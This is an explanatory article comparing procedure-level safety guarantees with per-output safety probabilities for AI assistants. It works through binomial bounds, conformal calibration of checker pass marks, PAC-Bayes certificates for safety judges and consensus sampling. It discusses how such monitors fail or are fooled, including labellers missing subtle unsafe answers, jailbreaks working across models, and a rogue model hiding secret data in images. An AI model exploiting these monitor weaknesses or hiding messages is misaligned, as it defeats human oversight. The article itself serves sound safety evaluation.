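# Safety guarantees for a procedure and safety probabilities for a single AI output

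## Two meanings of a safety percentage

A safety percentage is a figure such as "99.9% safe" that a developer, evaluator or regulator attaches to an AI system. It can mean that the process is reliable, so that at least 99.9% of its answers will be safe over many uses, or that a single answer has a 99.9% probability of being safe, given everything known about it. The process reading belongs to frequentist statistics, which defines probability as a frequency over repeated trials. The single-answer reading belongs to Bayesian statistics, which uses probability to measure uncertainty. The two numbers can differ widely for the same system and test data. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that even people with long statistical experience mix up readings of this kind.

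The question of "how often" arises because the same request can get a different answer each time. Language models, the systems behind AI assistants, usually draw each next piece of text at random from probabilities they compute. Researchers now publish both kinds of figure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on how often a given prompt leads a model to produce harmful text. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the probability that the response a model is writing will end up unsafe, so that the system can stop the response early.

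### The running example

An AI assistant drafts an answer to a request, and a checker (an automatic classifier or a second model acting as judge) passes or rejects the draft. The assistant redrafts until a draft passes, and the user sees only that draft. Before launch, the developer ran 3,000 requests typical of expected use through the whole process. Human reviewers read the 3,000 resulting answers and found nothing unsafe.

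In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) say that a standard way to protect users is to audit a model's response and let the model try again until it produces a safe one. They also warn that a well-behaved model may produce unsafe text only once in a million tries, too rarely for any practical test to catch. A system with that rate would pass all 3,000 tests in a run about 99.7% of the time, but a system a thousand times worse would still pass them all about 5% of the time.

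The *procedure* is the whole process that produces answers: the prompt, the model, the random sampling, the checker, and the rule for returning, redrafting or abstaining. Changing the checker creates a new procedure, to which the results of the 3,000 tests no longer apply. The *returned output* is the one response that the procedure gives the user. An output is *unsafe* if a stated labeller, here the human reviewers, judges that it belongs to a set of outputs defined in advance as unacceptable. The labeller must be different from the checker. If the checker's verdict defined "unsafe", every returned output would be safe by definition, and the test could not reveal any unsafe ones.

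A safety percentage can mean either of two things. A *procedure guarantee* is a bound on how often a procedure returns an unsafe output over repeated use. An *output probability* is the probability that a particular returned output is unsafe, given what is known about it.

A single safe answer is weak evidence that the process behind it is safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model gave one response to each request, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Many of those requests had a small chance of producing a harmful response, which a single try would nearly always miss.

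### Terms, with a number for each

A *prior* is a probability assigned before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. A reviewer might give a draft a 2% chance of being unsafe before the checker runs (the prior) and a 0.2% chance once the checker has passed it (the posterior).

The *confidence level* is the share of repeated studies in which a method's bound would be correct. Suppose 1,000 teams each test the assistant on 3,000 fresh requests and each compute a bound with a 95% method. About 950 of the bounds, or more, will be true. A claim such as "at least 99.9% safe, with 95% confidence" therefore holds two percentages with different jobs. The 99.9% concerns the procedure's rate of safe outputs, while the 95% concerns the statistical method that produced the bound. (Three thousand clean tests happen to support almost exactly this claim.)

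A *marginal* guarantee holds on average over prompts, calibration data or both. A *conditional* guarantee holds within a stated group of cases. If 90% of an assistant's requests are office tasks that never go wrong, and 10% are medical questions that get unsafe answers 1% of the time, its marginal safety rate is 99.9% and its safety rate conditional on a medical question is 99%.

*Calibration data* are labelled examples that an engineer uses to set a threshold. For example, an engineer might use 500 labelled drafts to set the checker's pass mark. Probabilities are *calibrated*, in a different sense of the word, when they match observed frequencies. If 200 answers are each given a 10% chance of being unsafe, about 20 should turn out to be unsafe.

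A *reference class* is the group of similar cases used to assign a probability to a single case. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) gives an example from a study of released offenders, in which those with low activity in one brain region had a 52% chance of rearrest and those with high activity had a 31% chance. For a newly released man with low activity, the probability of rearrest is 52% if the reference class is the low-activity group, but different if it is released offenders as a whole.

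### A finished answer is already safe or unsafe

Once the assistant has returned an answer, the text and the definition of "unsafe" are both fixed, so the reviewers would either label the answer unsafe or not. Running the procedure again would produce other texts without changing this one. In the repeated-sampling sense, the probability that this answer is unsafe is therefore either 0 or 1, although nobody has yet checked which. A rate of 0.1% is the share of answers that would be unsafe if the procedure were run many times.

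Similarly, a coin that has landed under someone's shoe already shows heads or tails, but an even-money bet on heads is still sensible for anyone who has not seen it. The 50% measures the bettor's ignorance, and an output probability is the same kind of number. Dawid describes such personal probabilities as depending on the event, the person who assigns them and the information that person has. Two people can therefore assign different output probabilities to one answer without either being mistaken. For example, a user sees only the finished text, while an engineer who reads the log and learns that the checker rejected eleven earlier drafts has more reason to worry.

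The figure in *ProbGuard* falls between these two meanings. It applies to a single unfinished response. The method samples many continuations from the current point and has a judge label each one, so the figure is a frequency over possible endings. Once the response is finished, there are no endings left to sample, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the text is safe.

### A valid 95% that nobody should believe

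A procedure's success rate can differ greatly from the probability that a particular output is right. For example, a procedure could ignore the data and randomly return the set of all possible values 95% of the time and the empty set otherwise. Whatever the true value is, the returned set contains it exactly 95% of the time. Statisticians call this share *coverage*, and the claim of 95% coverage is valid. But once someone sees the result, the probability that it contains the true value is 100% for the full set and 0% for the empty set.

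In the running example, an evaluator could roll a twenty-sided die instead of reading any of the 3,000 answers. If the die lands on one, the evaluator reports that no unsafe rate is possible, and otherwise that the unsafe rate lies between 0% and 100%. This procedure has a 95% confidence level because the reported range contains the true rate on 19 of the 20 equally likely rolls.

The procedure is a standard example among specialists. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on methods that surround a model's prediction with a set of possible values, write it as an equation and call the result "completely uninformative". *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a version without the dice, the "Trivial Predictor", as a baseline. For a 95% target, it would issue nineteen infinite sets for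 every empty one on a fixed schedule, and so meet the coverage target exactly. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, describe a similar 50% procedure that takes two measurements and returns all numbers if the first is larger and no numbers if it is not.

No serious evaluator would use any of these. Statisticians choose among valid methods by a further criterion, usually how small the returned sets are, which rules out the silly procedure. But the gap also arises with more sensible procedures. Morey and colleagues retell an old problem about a lost submersible, 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch at its midpoint. It releases two bubbles, each from a random point along its length. Each bubble is equally likely to rise on either side of the hatch, so the stretch between them contains the hatch half the time and is a valid 50% interval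 that uses all the data.

Suppose the bubbles surface at the 4-metre and 6-metre marks. Neither can be more than 5 metres from the hatch, so the hatch lies between 1 and 9. If every spot in that 8-metre range is equally plausible, the 2-metre interval between the bubbles has a 25% chance of containing the hatch. If the bubbles had surfaced at 1 and 7, the hatch would have to lie between 2 and 6, so the interval would certainly contain it. The procedure's 50% success rate is correct in both cases, but rescuers who have seen the bubbles should put the probability that the interval contains the hatch at 25% in the first case and 100% in the second.

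### Neyman's refusal and Jaynes's astronaut

Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who set out the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, made this distinction. Suppose a sample has given the limits 1 and 2. Neyman asked whether one can then say that the true value lies between 1 and 2 with the method's stated probability, and wrote, in a passage that Morey and colleagues quote, that the answer is "obviously in the negative". The true value is a constant, so in Neyman's theory the probability that it lies between 1 and 2 is either 0 or 1. He compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, who knows how often the house will win over many games, but who cannot use the fact that the ball has stopped at sector 1 to guess how the gamblers have bet.

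Neyman offered a rule of conduct. The user of an interval acts as if the true value were inside it, and in the long run is right at the method's stated rate. The long run can include unrelated problems. An evaluator who certifies a thousand different AI systems with exact 95% methods will be right about 950 times, but can't tell from the confidence level which 50 or so certificates are wrong. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* recounts how Egon Pearson, Neyman's collaborator, accepted that on this view two methods with different probabilities can yield the same interval. Pearson saw no inconsistency, because each probability belongs to the use of a method, not to the interval.

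Some statisticians thought this answered the wrong question. Arthur Bowley, discussing an early paper by Neyman, wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He wanted the chance that the quantity lay within these particular limits, and he saw that this would require a prior.

Writers also disagree about how much Neyman's refusal rules out. In the blog post *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects to the idea that intervals carry no useful information once the data are in. He argues that people can rely on long-run frequencies here, as they do when they bet on roulette. That is reasonable as long as nothing visible distinguishes the present case from the others in the long run. The bubbles do distinguish it, and the wording of a request or a string of rejected drafts may too.

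The best-known complaint comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, an advocate of Bayesian methods, in *Confidence Intervals vs Bayesian Intervals* (1976). Snell and Griffiths (2025) quote it at the start of their discussion in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*. Jaynes wrote that an astronaut about to leave on a five-year flight to Mars would take little comfort in hearing of 95 percent confidence about the average life of "an imaginary population of space vehicles like yours". The astronaut would much rather hear of a "95 percent probability that *this* vehicle will operate without breakdown for ten years".

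Jaynes made two changes between those sentences. He replaced confidence with probability, and the average of a fleet with one vehicle. Snell and Griffiths make only the first change. They observe that a frequentist calculation suits someone who knows the true state of nature but not the data, whereas in practice people have the data and don't know the state of nature. Their method therefore gives probabilities for the average loss on future cases, given the observed calibration data. That average still describes the fleet. A probability for this vehicle, or this answer, requires a prior and specific information about it. Neyman objected that analysts seldom have a prior they can justify.

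### Which decision needs which number

When a regulator or company board approves a system, it is deciding about every answer the system will give. It cannot see those answers yet and cares about how many will be unsafe, so it needs a procedure guarantee. At a rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 in every million answers would be unsafe. A team choosing between two checkers and an insurer pricing a year of use also need a procedure guarantee.

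Someone deciding whether to act on one answer needs an output probability. The safety of a million other replies, most of them on unrelated subjects, doesn't help a nurse who has asked the assistant about a drug dose. She needs to know how likely this reply is to be dangerously wrong, given the drug, the patient and the text in front of her, and she will tolerate far less risk than someone who asked for a birthday poem. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and approve the assistant for hospitals because a poem had a very low output probability of harm.

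Some decisions need both a guarantee for the procedure and a probability for each output. An operator who sends doubtful answers to a human before release needs each answer's safety probability to decide which ones to hold back. The rule for holding answers back is part of the procedure, so whoever approves it needs to know how often it will let unsafe answers through.

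## Computing a guarantee for the procedure

### Counting failures in a test run

The 3,000 clean tests already support a procedure guarantee. Suppose the assistant returns unsafe answers at an unknown rate p. The chance that n independent requests all get safe answers is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

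p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general version in 1934. If x of the n answers are unsafe, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing x or fewer unsafe answers would be 5%. One unsafe answer in 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and two to about 0.21%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound. With no failures, its upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, which is 0.12% for 3,000 tests. A risk report should therefore state which version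 it uses.

The calculation treats the test requests and the model's sampling as random, and the rate p as fixed but unknown. It assumes the requests are independent draws from the same mix that users will send, and that the procedure doesn't change afterwards. The developer must also plan the test run in advance and report it whatever the result. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the test and report only a clean run, and an assistant that is unsafe once in 1,000 answers has a 64% chance of at least one clean run in twenty attempts.

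*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* applies the formula to a single fixed prompt, so only the model's sampling is random. Three thousand clean answers to one prompt give the same 0.12% as one clean answer to each of 3,000 prompts, but the result covers only that one prompt. In one experiment, the researchers limited Microsoft's Phi-4 model to about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of generated text in total and saw no harmful response. The upper bound was 26.4%, the value the formula gives for 12 clean responses.

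The paper's main contribution is a lower bound on the rate of harmful responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The algorithm searches the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true rate, however much the search has missed, so this bound needs no confidence level. When the researchers asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B about the best ways to rob a bank, the lower bound at one setting was 1.3 in a million and the upper bound from sampling was 10%. The range is very wide, but the lower bound is enough to refute a claim that the model never gives a harmful answer to that question.

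### Setting the checker's pass mark

The binomial bound applies only to a finished procedure. An engineer who is still choosing the checker's pass mark can use *conformal prediction*, which sets the pass mark from ranked calibration data. Suppose the checker gives each draft a safety score between 0 and 1, and the engineer wants at most 20% of unsafe drafts to pass.

1. The engineer collects nine drafts that reviewers have labelled unsafe and that played no part in training the checker.
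2. The checker scores them. In increasing order, the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.24, 0.33, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.77.
3. The engineer computes (1 − 0.20) × (9 + 1) = 8, rounding up if the result is not a whole number, and takes the eighth score, 0.58.
4. From then on, only drafts that score above 0.58 pass.

This works because a new unsafe draft, if it comes from the same source as the nine, is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It passes only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a 20% chance. This result doesn't depend on the quality of the checker. A checker that scored drafts at random would still meet the target, but it would also reject about 80% of the safe drafts.

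Nine drafts are too few for a much stricter target. For a 5% target, the required rank is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the engineer would have to reject everything. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 unsafe drafts, which are hard to collect from a model that rarely produces any.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* presents the rule in its more common form, for prediction sets. There the score measures how badly a possible answer fits the patterns in earlier data, and the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. With a 10% error level, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to arrive in any order. The 90% is an average over random draws of both the calibration data and the new case.

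*Conformal risk control* extends the method from simple misses to other kinds of loss. Each calibration case has a loss between 0 and 1 at every possible pass mark. The engineer picks the most lenient pass mark that satisfies

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 is the largest possible loss on the new case. The expected loss on the new case is then no higher than the target. For example, an assistant might draft once and either return the draft or abstain, with a loss of 1 for returning an unsafe draft. With 99 labelled requests and a 5% target, the engineer can choose the most lenient pass mark that lets through at most four unsafe drafts.

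This rule requires that raising the pass mark never increases the loss on any case. The assistant in the running example breaks that condition because it redrafts. Suppose its first draft is safe and scores 0.6, and its second is unsafe and scores 0.9. A pass mark of 0.5 returns the safe draft, while a stricter mark of 0.7 rejects it and returns the unsafe one. The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular fitted pass mark may miss the target.

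### Certifying the pass mark that was chosen

*Learn-then-test* calibration avoids both problems. The engineer lists the candidate pass marks in advance and uses calibration data to test, for each one, the hypothesis that its unsafe rate is above the target. The tests share a total allowance for error, δ, often 5%. In the simplest version, each of K candidates gets δ/K (the Bonferroni correction). With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, every pass mark for which the hypothesis is rejected meets the target. The engineer can choose the most useful of these pass marks. The method works even if the loss does not fall as the pass mark rises.

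Trying more pass marks on the same requests weakens the guarantee. If the developer tries ten on the same 3,000 requests, each test gets an allowance of 0.5%, and a pass mark with no failures has an upper bound of 1 − 0.005^(1/3000), or 0.18%. If the developer had fixed that pass mark beforehand, the same result would have given an upper bound of 0.10%.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows how large this penalty can become. Its system uses a language model to judge whether answers to factual questions are correct. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains, so the system needs two uncertainty thresholds. For each pair of thresholds, the researchers count the judge's errors among the verdicts it gives on calibration data and compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.

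That bound is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. But in the main experiments, the researchers search all the pairs and keep the one that lets the judge answer most often with a bound below the target. With 1,000 calibration questions, there are up to a million pairs. For a 10% error target, a pair fixed in advance needs at least 29 accepted verdicts with no errors. Correcting for a search over a million pairs raises that minimum to 160.

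In an appendix, Badshah and colleagues report how the correction changed the share of questions on which one judge gave a verdict. With a 10% target, the share fell from 63% to 1% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. With a 20% target, it fell from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The researchers argue that the correction is much too harsh because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, and they prefer the uncorrected thresholds in practice.

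Their evidence for the uncorrected version is that the average test error stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and benchmark. But an average can meet the target even if many individual thresholds miss it. On TriviaQA with a 15% target, the same judge's error averaged 14% over 100 random splits of the data and typically varied by one or two percentage points between splits. Some of the fitted thresholds therefore probably missed the target, perhaps more than the 5% that the stated confidence level allows. A risk report that gives 95% confidence in a fitted threshold should use a corrected method or test the threshold on fresh data.

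The web search also makes it harder to keep the procedure fixed. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, many pages had changed, but the average error on both benchmarks, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, remained below every target. A bigger change in the search results would still call for recalibration.

### When the training data must also serve as the test

A binomial bound on a checker requires labelled examples that the checker has not been trained on. If a team has only a few hundred labels, setting some aside can make the checker less accurate. *PAC-Bayes* bounds let the team use the same examples for training and certification, but the bounds are looser for more complicated trained models. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability over the draw of the data.

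Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to judges that label responses as safe or unsafe. They start with an existing safety judge, train a small adjustment to it, and compress that adjustment into as few bits as possible. Few adjustments have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit the training labels well by luck. With probability at least 1 − β over the labelled sample, the following holds for every possible adjustment at once:

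kl(a, b) ≤ [L ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n)) / β)] / n

Here a is the judge's error rate on the n training examples, b is its true error rate, and L is the length of the description in bits, including a little overhead. The left side measures the distance between the two rates: kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The certificate is the largest b that satisfies the inequality. (Lamb and colleagues write the bound in an equivalent form.)

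Suppose a judge errs on 15% of its training examples and its adjustment takes 90 bits to describe. With β at 5%, the certificate is about 33% for 792 training examples and about 16% for 300,000.

These sizes match two of Lamb and colleagues' benchmarks. On Egida, a set of 792 attempts to trick models into unsafe behaviour, the best certificates for five judges ranged from 36% to 40%. On BeaverTails, with about 300,000 examples, they ranged from 17% to 23%. LoRA, a standard way of adjusting a language model, needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and its certificates were 100%, so they guaranteed nothing. However, the compact adjustments' test error on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

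The sample of labelled prompts and responses is the random element. The prompts must come from the same mix as those in later use, and the model that generates the responses must keep the same weights, system prompt and sampling settings. The starting judge must not depend on the sample.

A certificate of 17% limits how often the judge is wrong, in either direction, on responses from that model. It is not a 17% limit on the share of returned answers that are unsafe. Passing an unsafe draft is only one kind of error, so the chance that a single draft is unsafe and passes is also at most 17%. That is far weaker than the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean tests of the whole procedure. A separate test set often gives a tighter bound on the judge's error, too. On Egida and a second small benchmark, ordinary held-out bounds became tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds once the researchers reserved about 10%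 of the data, and on a benchmark of 29,000 examples about 1% was enough. PAC-Bayes is most useful when even that many labels can't be set aside for testing.

### How many tries before an unsafe one

Users can regenerate a response, and attackers can try a prompt hundreds of times. For these cases, Davidov and colleagues define the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*, T, as the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. If each response is independently unsafe with probability one in a million, T averages a million, but the first unsafe response has a 10% chance of coming within about 105,000 tries.

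For each new prompt, the method predicts a number L such that T is at least L in, say, 90% of cases. It has four steps.

1. The researchers sample many responses to a set of training prompts and fit a model that predicts, from the prompt alone, how soon an unsafe response is likely to appear.
2. For each calibration prompt they choose a probability of testing it and a maximum number of responses. They make both choices before generating any, to stay within a budget.
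3. They sample responses to the selected prompts until an unsafe one appears or the maximum is reached. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts that they skipped.
4. They pick the least cautious setting of the prediction model at which the weighted share of prompts that failed before their predicted L is no more than 10%, and at which every more cautious setting also passes.

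After that, a new prompt needs only one query to the prediction model and no test responses at all.

The guarantee has two levels of probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training and calibration data, the share of new cases in which T is at least L is no lower than 90% minus a margin. With n calibration prompts and a largest weight of w, the margin is

√((2w² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n)

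The researchers tested the method on about 99,000 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, using a fifth of them for calibration. For that many prompts and a δ of 5%, the margin is 3.2 percentage points if every weight is 1, and 17.6 points if the largest weight is 10. The formal guarantee can therefore be well below 90%. In practice, the method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget tested. The experiment used about 30 million responses from a small Llama model.

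The prompts must be drawn independently from the mix that users will send, but successive responses to one prompt may depend on each other, so the method suits a chat in which each retry builds on the last. The 90% is again a marginal guarantee, so an operator can't pick the prompts with the highest predicted L and assume that 90% holds for those.

### Combining models when nobody knows which is safe

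All the methods so far rely on test data. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a guarantee without test data, but the guarantee is relative to the safety of other models. The paper addresses harms that inspection can't reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Its method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't require knowing which ones. It must also be able to compute the probability that each model gives to any response.

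In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws a response from it. It then accepts the response with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

The procedure abstains if it has accepted nothing after R rounds. With three models and s equal to 2, a response that the models give probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 has a 95% chance of being accepted. If one rogue model gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it one in a billion, its chance of being accepted is about 6 in a billion.

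For any fixed prompt and any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In a single round, the chance of returning a particular output is exactly the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is no more than the average of the probabilities that the s safest models assign to it. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the chance of returning an unsafe output in one round is at most the average risk of those s models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that average.

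If the two safest models average one unsafe output in 10,000 on a prompt, ten rounds give a bound of 1 in 1,000. This bound has no confidence level because the only randomness is in the algorithm's own draws. Someone still has to justify the figure of 1 in 10,000, perhaps with a binomial bound for each model on that prompt.

A low R keeps the risk down but makes the algorithm abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues give an example with three models, two of them safe, whose probabilities for the possible responses overlap by at least 20%. The chance of abstaining is then at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten rounds. Getting this limit below 1% requires 44 rounds, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk. For long texts, the overlap between ordinary language models may be tiny, in which case the algorithm would almost always abstain.

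In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with four rounds it never abstained. The exact binomial interval for 0 failures in 30 includes failure rates up to 12%, so the experiment is only a basic check that the algorithm works as expected.

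The guarantee also covers only one call at a time, and risk builds up over repeated calls. It offers little protection against a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training) if the same prompt works on most of the models. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a step that identifies and excludes models that are unsafe for a given task.

### Every bound inherits the labeller's mistakes

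The numbers above depend on how the outputs were labelled. If the reviewers in the running example catch only half of the unsafe answers, the 0.1% bound covers only the answers they would catch, and the bound on the true rate is 0.2%. If they catch one in ten, the bound on the true rate is 1%. In general, when reviewers miss unsafe answers but raise no false alarms, the corrected bound is the original bound divided by the share they catch. Running more tests doesn't correct this, because the reviewers would keep missing the same kinds of answer.

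The share of unsafe answers that reviewers catch is also hard to measure. Every returned answer has already passed the checker, so the unsafe ones are likely to be subtle. Reviewers who catch 95% of obviously unsafe texts may catch a much smaller share of these. If the reviewer is a language model similar to the checker, it may miss the same unsafe answers.

The published experiments mostly use automatic labellers. Davidov and colleagues used a toxicity classifier because nobody could label 30 million responses by hand, and they acknowledge that they treated its labels as correct. Several experiments in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three specified words or phrases. In one of them, a response warning the user that hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi is illegal counted as harmful because it also named a software package on the list. The lower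 bounds in these experiments are certain only for this keyword-based definition of harm.

Changing the labeller can change whether a system gives any verdicts. Badshah and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. On a benchmark of real search queries with a 15% error target, their system gave verdicts on 56% of questions when a language model compared answers with the reference by meaning, and on none when the wording had to match exactly. The questions and answers were the same in both cases, but the exact-match rule counted correct answers in different words as wrong, which made the judge look less accurate. The system met the error target under both labellers.

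Consensus sampling is a partial exception, because its theorem holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs. Estimating the safe models' risk still requires labels.

### What each method allows an evaluator to claim

The table uses the numbers from the examples above. In every row, "unsafe" and "wrong" mean as judged by the stated labeller.

| Method | What is random | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
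| Exact binomial bound, many prompts | The test requests and the model's sampling | "With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of requests like those we tested get an unsafe answer." |
| Exact binomial bound, one prompt | The model's sampling | "With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of answers to this prompt are unsafe." |
| Conformal prediction | The calibration drafts and the new draft | "On average over calibration sets, an unsafe draft has at most a 20% chance of passing the checker." |
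| Conformal risk control | The calibration requests, the new request and the drafts | "On average over calibration sets, at most 5% of requests get an unsafe answer." |
| Learn-then-test | The calibration requests and the model's sampling | "With 95% confidence, the pass mark we chose keeps the rate of unsafe answers at or below 0.18%." |
| PAC-Bayes certificate | The labelled examples, which also served for training | "With 95% confidence, this judge is wrong about at most 17% of this model's responses." |
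| Lower bound on time-to-unsafe-sampling | The training and calibration data for the 95%; the new prompt and its responses for the 90% | "With 95% confidence, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than predicted in at least 90% of new cases, less the stated margin." |
| Consensus sampling | The algorithm's draws for one prompt | "For this prompt, the chance of an unsafe output is at most ten times the average for the two safest models." |

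## What the guarantee averages over

Every guarantee about a procedure is an average. The 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean tests averages over users' requests and the model's random sampling. A conformal guarantee also averages over the calibration data the engineer might have collected. The average can meet its target even if some calibration sets, some prompts or the accepted answers fall far short of it.

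### The calibration data

In the earlier example, the engineer set the checker's pass mark from nine unsafe drafts. The 20% chance that a new unsafe draft would pass is an average over such sets of nine. A single set can give a much too lenient pass mark, for instance if all nine drafts happen to score unusually low.

Statisticians know how much the true rate varies. If the engineer uses the kth lowest of n scores as the threshold, and no two scores are equal, the share of future cases that score at or below it follows a Beta distribution:

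actual coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The average of this distribution is k/(n + 1). Coverage here is the share of unsafe drafts that the checker stops. With nine drafts and the eighth score, it follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution and averages 80%. But the pass mark has a 20% chance of letting through more than 30% of unsafe drafts, and a 7% chance of letting through more than 40%.

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the conformal rule uses the 901st score. Coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, and more than 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. With ten examples, coverage falls below 85% for about 20% of calibration sets.

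In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same figure in an experiment. They trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon, then calibrated it with many different sets of images at a 90% target. With sets of ten images, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the sets gave less than 85%. With sets of 200, such large shortfalls disappeared.

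Kladny and colleagues argue that the standard guarantee presumes frequent recalibration with fresh data, whereas a hospital would typically calibrate once and use the same threshold for every patient. The guarantee still holds on average over the calibration sets the hospital might draw. But if the hospital draws an unlucky set, all of its patients get lower coverage, even if other hospitals draw better sets. The criticism doesn't apply to learn-then-test calibration, whose confidence level refers to the threshold the engineer chose.

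In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism on behalf of engineers who use fast approximate models in place of slow simulations. They point out that even a large dataset becomes small when engineers calibrate separately for each region of an aircraft. If 1,000 examples are divided among 20 regions, for instance, each region gets 50, and its coverage could easily be anywhere from 81% to 97% when the target is 90%.

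They propose a guarantee about the coverage of the single predictor that the engineers will use. The Beta distribution can be used to calculate the threshold and number of examples that such a guarantee requires. With 1,000 examples, an engineer who uses the 916th score instead of the 901st can have 95% confidence that this threshold covers at least 90% of cases. Nine unsafe drafts are too few to give 95% confidence that the checker stops 80% of such drafts, even with the highest score as the threshold, and at least 14 are needed.

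### A stricter rule and its price

Conformal risk control has the same weakness. Its formula gives equal weights to the n calibration losses and the extra loss of 1. Snell and Griffiths treat the weights as uncertain instead:

weighted loss = U₁ × loss₁ + … + Uₙ × lossₙ + Uₙ₊₁ × 1

Here the losses are in increasing order. The weights U are random numbers that sum to 1, with every combination equally likely (a Dirichlet distribution). The method draws the weights many times and picks the most lenient threshold at which at least 95% of the draws give a weighted loss within the target. If it instead compared the average weighted loss across draws with the target, it would reproduce conformal risk control.

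In the earlier example with 99 labelled requests and a 5% target, conformal risk control accepted a pass mark that let through four unsafe drafts. With random weights, that pass mark meets the target in only 56% of draws. The stricter rule allows at most one unsafe draft. For yes-or-no losses like these, it gives the same limit as the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.

Snell and Griffiths compared the two rules in a simulation with ten calibration examples and a target risk of 0.4. They chose a loss whose true average they could calculate for any threshold, so they could tell when a threshold exceeded the target. In 10,000 trials, each with a fresh calibration set, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials and the stricter rule in 0.11%.

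Another test of the rules used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs, and the model had to list the objects in each one. The risk was the share of objects the model missed. Each of the 10,000 trials used 1,000 photographs for calibration and 3,952 for testing. The risk exceeded the target in 43.76% of trials under conformal risk control and in 5.11% under the stricter rule.

These results are consistent with the marginal guarantee, which limits only the average risk over calibration sets. In the simulation, that average was 0.336 for conformal risk control, below the 0.4 target. A rule whose average is just below the target will often miss the target on individual calibration sets, and more data doesn't prevent this. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, about 48% of calibration sets give a conformal threshold that covers less than 90%, but only about 2% give one that covers less than 88%.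 The 43.76% on MS-COCO may therefore be mostly small misses. A risk report that gives the frequency of misses should also give their size.

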